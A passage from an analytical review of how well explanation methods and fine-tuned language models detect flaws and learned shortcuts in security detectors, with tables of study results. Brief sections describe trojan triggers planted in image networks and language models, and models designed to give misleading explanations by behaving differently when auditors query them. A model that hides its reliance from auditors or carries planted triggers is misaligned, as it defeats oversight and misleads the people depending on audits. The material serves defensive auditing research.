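A patch is a natural intervention test because it often changes only a line or two. A detector that responds to the flaw should change its verdict when the patch removes it. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied this test to five language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to separate vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones, then tested it on vulnerable functions and their patched versions. They also trained versions of the models to write out their reasoning before answering. The results for Llama 3.1 are typical.

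| Training | Safe functions in the test | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Unrelated | 85.0% | 23.7% |
| Answer only | Patched | 97.0% | 94.4% |
| With reasoning | Unrelated | 67.2% | 30.2% |
| With reasoning | Patched | 69.4% | 64.6% |

All five answer-only models flagged 94% to 95% of patched functions as vulnerable. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models recognise code that resembles vulnerable code, but not the flaw itself. They credit reasoning with reducing these false alarms, but it reduced detection almost as much. The gap between the detection and false-alarm rates was 2.6 percentage points without reasoning and 4.8 with it, so neither version could reliably tell a flaw from its repair.

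The answer-only result may overstate how often the model fails to recognise repairs in unfamiliar code. Both tests drew on the same pool of vulnerable functions, yet the model flagged 85% of them in one test and 97% in the other. If the researchers split the two datasets separately, some functions in the patch test could have appeared in the training data, labelled vulnerable. The model might then have flagged their patched versions because it had memorised a near-identical function, though that would still be a failure to recognise the repair.

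Huang and colleagues also made changes that do not affect what the code does, such as renaming functions and adding comments. F1 scores fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for the answer-only models, and by no more than about one point for most of the reasoning models. These tests measure each model's overall behaviour, so they can show that a model fails but not which features cause the failure. Detection Alignment, a method from *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025), can help narrow down the cause. It uses local explanations to identify the lines that contributed most to a verdict, which an auditor can compare with the lines that contain the flaw.

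### Looking for a vulnerability circuit

In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) gave 236 vulnerable and 236 safe functions from PrimeVul to Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters and no special training for the task. They gathered module-level evidence by studying the model's individual neurons and its attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on.

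The five attention heads that differed most between the classes all focused more sharply on safe functions. Al Atiiq and colleagues call them safety detectors and propose that the model labels code vulnerable when it doesn't find familiar protections, such as a check on a buffer's size. They then disabled parts of the model and retested functions that it had classified correctly.

| Part disabled | Vulnerable functions still correct | Safe functions still correct |
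|---|---|---|
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| One of the five attention heads | 61.5% | 95.1% |

These parts affect the classification, but the last row contradicts the proposed explanation. If the head detected safe code, disabling it should have made the model classify safe functions as vulnerable. Instead, 95% of the safe functions kept their label, and the model now classified more than a third of the vulnerable ones as safe.

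Function length could also explain the differences between the classes. Vulnerable functions activated several times as many internal units as safe ones, possibly just because they were longer. Attention also tends to spread out over a longer input, so a head could look more focused on safe functions because they were shorter. Al Atiiq and colleagues do not report comparing functions of equal length, so the parts of the model they found may respond to length, the same property that Weissberg and colleagues measured from outside the model.

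## How reliably explanations catch shortcuts

Published audits describe the shortcuts that researchers found. A detection rate also requires the number they missed:

detection rate = shortcuts found / (shortcuts found + shortcuts missed)

Suppose an audit of a malware detector exposes four shortcuts. The audit caught 100% of them if the detector had no others, but only 25% if it had twelve more, and its report would look the same in both cases. Researchers are also more likely to publish audits that find shortcuts, so the literature probably overstates how well these methods work.

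Researchers test an explanation method by planting a shortcut in the training data, confirming that the trained model relies on it, and checking whether the method reveals it. To measure false alarms, they apply the same method to a model that does not rely on the shortcut.

### Tags, stripes and blur

The best-known test of this kind used images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained a small network and a larger one, ResNet-50, on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They added one of three signals to the training images of one class: a hospital's text tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

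To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes, then measured the share that the network reassigned to the signal's class. They called a network "spurious" if this share was above 85%, and "normal" if it was below 10% for every signal and class.

The four attribution methods tested, which include Gradients and Integrated Gradients, each produce a map of the pixels that influenced the model's prediction. The table gives the range of the four methods' average similarity scores, where 1 means two maps are identical.

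| Maps compared | Tag, hands | Tag, dogs | Blur, hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network's map and the signal's true location | 0.65–0.81 | 0.71–0.88 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Normal network's map and the signal's true location | 0.46–0.61 | 0.73–0.81 | Not reported |
| Both networks' maps, on images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.39–0.64 | 0.24–0.64 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. On the dog pictures, the Gradients map matched the tag's location slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). An auditor could not tell from a highlighted tag which network had produced the map.

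The maps hardly pointed to the blur. However, an appendix table gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, so the blur result is less certain than the tag result.

The last row represents an auditor who does not know about the signal and has no images that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this auditor, but their scores only partly support this. On the hand X-rays with a tag, three of the four methods scored below 0.4, which they describe as weak similarity, so the two networks' maps did differ. An auditor would find this difference hard to use, though, because auditors rarely have a normal network for comparison, and two sound networks may also produce different maps.

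*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown signals, and proposes a score that is comparable across all types of explanation. But even if an explanation contains traces of a shortcut, a reader may not notice them.

### Confirming a suspicion and finding the unknown

Adebayo and colleagues also tested concept activation, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user chooses and illustrates with examples. The method detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur, and it did not falsely flag the normal networks. When the researchers tested only ordinary concepts, such as parts of the hand, they could not distinguish the spurious network from the normal one.

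One way to avoid choosing concepts by hand is to cut each image into segments and treat those as concepts. In tests, this isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

The third type of explanation ranks training images by their influence on an output. It showed the signal only when the auditor already had an image containing it. Adebayo and colleagues applied this ranking to a simpler model that imitated the network, so this result is less direct evidence about the network itself.

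All three methods therefore worked best for confirming a suspicion, which is also the aim of many security audits. Perasso and colleagues used domain knowledge to choose three irrelevant regions of a program file before measuring their influence, so their score could not have revealed reliance on any other region. Mohammed and Zhang came closer to planting a shortcut by controlling the share of packed files. But their detectors also appeared to use certificates, which the researchers had not planted, so there was no complete list of shortcuts to check the explanations against.

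A global ranking of tabular features includes every column, so an auditor can notice the start time without having suspected it. Images have no list of named features, so unsuspected shortcuts are harder to discover in them. In security data, the closest equivalent to the blur is a shortcut that no single column represents, such as a combination of fields.

### Planted triggers

A trojan, or backdoor, is a planted rule that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer when an input contains a trigger. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object. Four triggers were small patches, four were visual styles such as wood grain, and four were ordinary objects. For example, the network learned to label any picture containing a fork as a cicada.

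One study first tested 16 attribution methods on images containing a patch, comparing the maps they produced with the patch's location. Most did little or no better than an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network.

They then tried nine methods that generate images from scratch that make the classifier give a chosen output, so the auditor does not need any examples of the trigger. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who had to pick each trigger from eight options, where random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method brought average accuracy to 50%, and none helped people identify style triggers.

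Newer methods did better. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports five teams' attempts to identify four secret triggers, all ordinary objects. Fifteen of the 20 guesses were correct. Two teams identified all four triggers, and both compared the altered network with a clean one. A security auditor seldom has a clean version, because the artefact is usually in all the available training data.

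These results do not give a false alarm rate, because every survey question had a correct answer among its options and the competitors knew that a trigger existed for each of the four target classes. Triggers also differ from ordinary shortcuts because they are rare in the training data and networks tend to learn them strongly, whereas a shortcut may appear in most of the records an auditor already has.

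*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a 2023 competition to recover triggers planted in language models. Competitors could find some text that produced the target output much more easily than they could recover the planted trigger, and they had difficulty distinguishing planted triggers from unintended ones. Similarly, if an explanation of a security detector highlights a feature that nobody planted, that feature may be a false alarm or a real shortcut that the researchers did not know about.

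### Detection and false-alarm rates since 2025

Some newer studies report detection rates. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) trained a model on each dataset before and after planting a shortcut. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) planted shortcuts in classifiers that combine images and text, and flagged predictions that relied unusually heavily on one of the two. Its review threshold sets how unusual a prediction must be to be flagged.

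| Test | Planted shortcuts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Time series | 79% | 0% |
| Image shortcuts, threshold 0.10 | 100% | 0% |
| Text shortcuts, threshold 0.10 | 73.8% | 0% |
| Text shortcuts, threshold 0.20 | 81.0% | 4.4% and 6.7% on two datasets |

The false alarm rates of zero are encouraging but imprecise. The time-series percentages are consistent with 19 successes on 24 datasets. If there were 24, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 12%. The image-and-text method also depends on the shortcut being unusual. If most attacks in a dataset come from one machine, the detector will normally rely on that machine, so a search for abnormal reliance could miss the shortcut.

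Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, address discovery more directly, in text classifiers:

1. Ask a language model to suggest superficial patterns in the training texts, without showing it the labels.
2. Write each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
3. Keep the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another.
4. Check whether the classifier overuses that label when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
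5. Edit the pattern out of individual texts while preserving their meaning, and measure how the classifier's output changes.

The method was applied to two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge how one sentence relates to another. The final test confirmed 9 of 10 candidate shortcuts for BERT but only 6 for RoBERTa, although both had trained on the same data. For a sentiment task, it confirmed none, and retraining to remove the candidate patterns did not help.

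Nine of the ten suggested patterns survived the intervention test. This is not a detection rate, because nobody knows how many shortcuts BERT had. The procedure should suit security text such as malicious prompts, but editing an attack without changing what it does would be harder than rewording an ordinary sentence.

False alarms also remain a problem on tabular data. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) added a feature that correlated with a model's output but the model had not learned to use. A sound explanation should ignore that feature, but in the image example, several methods assigned it importance.

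Module-level methods have mixed results. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), sparse autoencoders have shown promise when spurious features are simple, but often find nothing useful on out-of-distribution data.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues altered network records to evade an intrusion detector, then checked how often an explanation ranked an altered feature first. Ordinary LIME did so 6.4% of the time, compared with 15.2% for their version, which follows protocol rules. An altered feature ranked in the top three 20.0% of the time with ordinary LIME and 38.4% with their version. These results show that LIME can miss a known change, but they do not give a detection rate for shortcuts, because the changes were made to individual records rather than learned in training.

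*A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2024) found no consistent explanations that carried over between the settings it studied, and it advises researchers to stop relying on feature-based explanations. This advice goes further than the evidence requires, because a method that gives inconsistent explanations can still suggest features to test.

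### A proof that attributions can be uninformative

These failures are not all due to poor software. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit for any attribution method with two properties, both of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients have:

- **Completeness**: the attributions for an input add up to the model's output minus its average output on a set of reference inputs, called the baseline.
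- **Linearity**: if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Suppose a detector uses only connection duration, and an auditor wants to know whether a slightly different duration would change its score for a ten-second connection. With one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution. Here are four possible detectors.

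| Detector | Score at ten seconds | Average score | Attribution | Effect of a small change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | None |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Large |
| C | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | None |
| D | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Large |

An attribution of 0 or 0.40 does not show whether duration is important near ten seconds, because the average depends on durations far from ten seconds. A detector can have the same average whether its score is flat or steep near the record.

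The theorem extends this to models with many features. Sensitivity is the probability of flagging a model that responds to the feature near the record, and specificity is the probability of not flagging one that does not. For any rule that uses only the attributions for that record,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Both are worst-case values over all the models under consideration. A rule that flags every responsive model at least 80% of the time must therefore also flag some unresponsive model at least 80% of the time, so in the worst case it does no better than flagging models at random with 80% probability.

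The proof needs three assumptions. The feature must be able to vary within a range around its current value, some of the baseline must lie outside that range, and the models must be flexible enough to behave differently inside and outside it. Neural networks normally satisfy the last assumption.

To check whether their worst case was typical, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight ordinary datasets, none of which concerned security. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods, including Gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data but not on images.

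### What the proof leaves open

The theorem does not apply to every method an auditor might use.

| Method | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|
| SHAP for one record and a feature with many values | Yes, under the three assumptions |
| SHAP for a yes-or-no feature | No, because the feature cannot change slightly |
| SHAP averaged over many records | Not directly, because the average uses more than one explanation |
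| Permutation importance | No, because it measures the effect of shuffling on the detector's errors |
| A surrogate tree | No, because it imitates outputs instead of dividing them among features |
| An intervention test | No, because it queries the detector after changing the feature |

Methods outside the theorem can still fail, as the VPN tree did despite its perfect fidelity.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues proved that if two detectors agree on every record that obeys the protocol rules, any explanation method that queries only such records must give both detectors the same explanation. A method that also queries records that break the rules may explain the two detectors differently, even though they behave identically on valid traffic.

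Intervention tests have a more favourable guarantee. Bilodeau and colleagues consider an auditor who changes one feature to *n* random nearby values and watches the output. The test never flags a model that ignores the feature in that range, and its sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε / *L*δ)ⁿ

Here δ is how far the auditor moves the feature, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, and *L* is the fastest rate at which the output can change. Twenty-two queries give a sensitivity of about 90% if ε = 0.05 and *L* and δ are both 1.

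This guarantee assumes that the output changes gradually. Many security detectors use decision trees, whose outputs jump at thresholds, so the test could miss a narrow sensitive range. The number of queries also grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for ten features in one example. It is therefore practical to test a specific suspected feature, but not to search every combination of several hundred features.

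### Rankings that change with the random seed

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a different limit for correlated features. Suppose a network address and a hardware address identify the same machine, and training can produce a detector that relies mainly on either one. A ranking that describes each detector correctly will put the network address first for one and the hardware address first for the other, so it cannot stay the same across training runs unless it ranks the two addresses equally.

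A survey of 77 public datasets found unstable feature-importance rankings in 68% of them. The paper describes this as a low estimate because the survey could easily have missed smaller effects. In the paper's idealised model of gradient boosting, the feature chosen first receives 1 / (1 − ρ²) times the importance of its correlated partner, where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.9, the ratio is about 5.3.

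The proposed remedy is to average each feature's SHAP scores over at least 25 separately trained models and rank the features by those averages. This is useful for studying a dataset or a training procedure, but less so for auditing one deployed detector, because the average may not describe any single model. If two detectors' rankings differ because the detectors themselves differ, both rankings may be correct.

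### The people who read explanations

An accurate explanation helps only if someone interprets it correctly. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives median ratings.

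| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, an attribution method | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only warned participants who saw concept activation rejected the spurious model. But even without a warning, participants who saw SmoothGrad or concept activation gave the spurious model a median rating one point lower than the normal model's, whereas participants without explanations rated both models 4. A rating of 3 might prompt further questions but would not necessarily stop anyone from deploying the model.

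*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) cites another user study in which the researchers knew which attributes biased the classifier, because they had generated the dataset. They asked participants to identify those attributes. Participants did no better with concept-based explanations than with none. The same was true of counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to get a different output. The review also cites evidence that faithfulness scores do not predict whether an explanation helps people.

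Security analysts might do better, because they know what a port or a certificate is for, but there is limited evidence either way. In a 2022 survey, Nadeem and colleagues found that only 14% of the security applications they reviewed included a user study of the explanations. Bhusal and colleagues asked security experts about explanations for three tasks, including malware detection, and concluded that the methods had very poor usability. The experts wanted clearer explanations that better fitted their knowledge.

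Analysts more easily accept an explanation that matches their expectations, whether or not it describes the detector. This can mislead an audit. The largest-packet rule for Heartbleed looked sensible, but the forest still missed every new attack that closed the connection.

### Explanations made misleading on purpose

People can also design a model so that its explanations hide what it relies on. Many explanation methods query the detector with artificial records, so a model that treats those records differently from real ones can look sound to the auditor but behave differently in use. Bhusal and colleagues warn that attackers may also manipulate inputs to produce misleading attributions, or use explanations to reconstruct parts of the training data.

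Such manipulation matters most when a company buys a detector or lets outsiders influence its training data. An in-house team is more likely to face an accidental shortcut. An auditor who has reason to distrust the supplier should give more weight to tests on newly collected, realistic data than to the supplier's explanations, and should keep those test records private.

### Is finding one fault enough?

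Defenders of explanation methods can reply that an audit does not need to find every shortcut. One confirmed fault is enough to justify repairing a detector, so a method that only occasionally finds one may still be worth using. UNMASK supports this view, since its early steps only have to suggest patterns for the intervention test to check. An explanation can also help when its details are wrong. Changing the three bytes in the VPN tree had no effect, but those bytes led Jacobs and colleagues to the missing Ethernet headers.

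How well the reply works depends on what happens after the check. Suppose that 40 of 100 detectors have a serious shortcut, and that a check catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors with a shortcut | 24 | 16 |
| Detectors without one | 12 | 48 |

A third of the 36 alarms are false. This is acceptable if the auditor tests each suspected feature before acting, because a false alarm then mainly adds work. It is more harmful if the developers delete the feature without testing it, since they may weaken a sound detector. Checking more features also makes a false alarm more likely. Ten independent checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have a 40% chance of producing at least one.

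False reassurance is harder to correct than a false alarm, because it prompts no follow-up test. In this example, 16 of the 64 detectors without an alarm have a shortcut. A clean result lowers the probability of a shortcut from 40% to 25%, which is useful but a poor reason to skip a test on new data.

An audit team can estimate these rates by planting shortcuts in copies of the training data. For malware, the team could add a harmless string to most of the malicious files, train several detectors, and confirm that they rely on the string. A colleague who does not know about the string would then audit these detectors alongside others trained on unmarked files. The team should also plant duplicated signals and combinations of fields, because a method that finds a single string may miss both. If the colleague reports some other feature, the team should test it before counting it as a false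 alarm, since the original data may contain other shortcuts.
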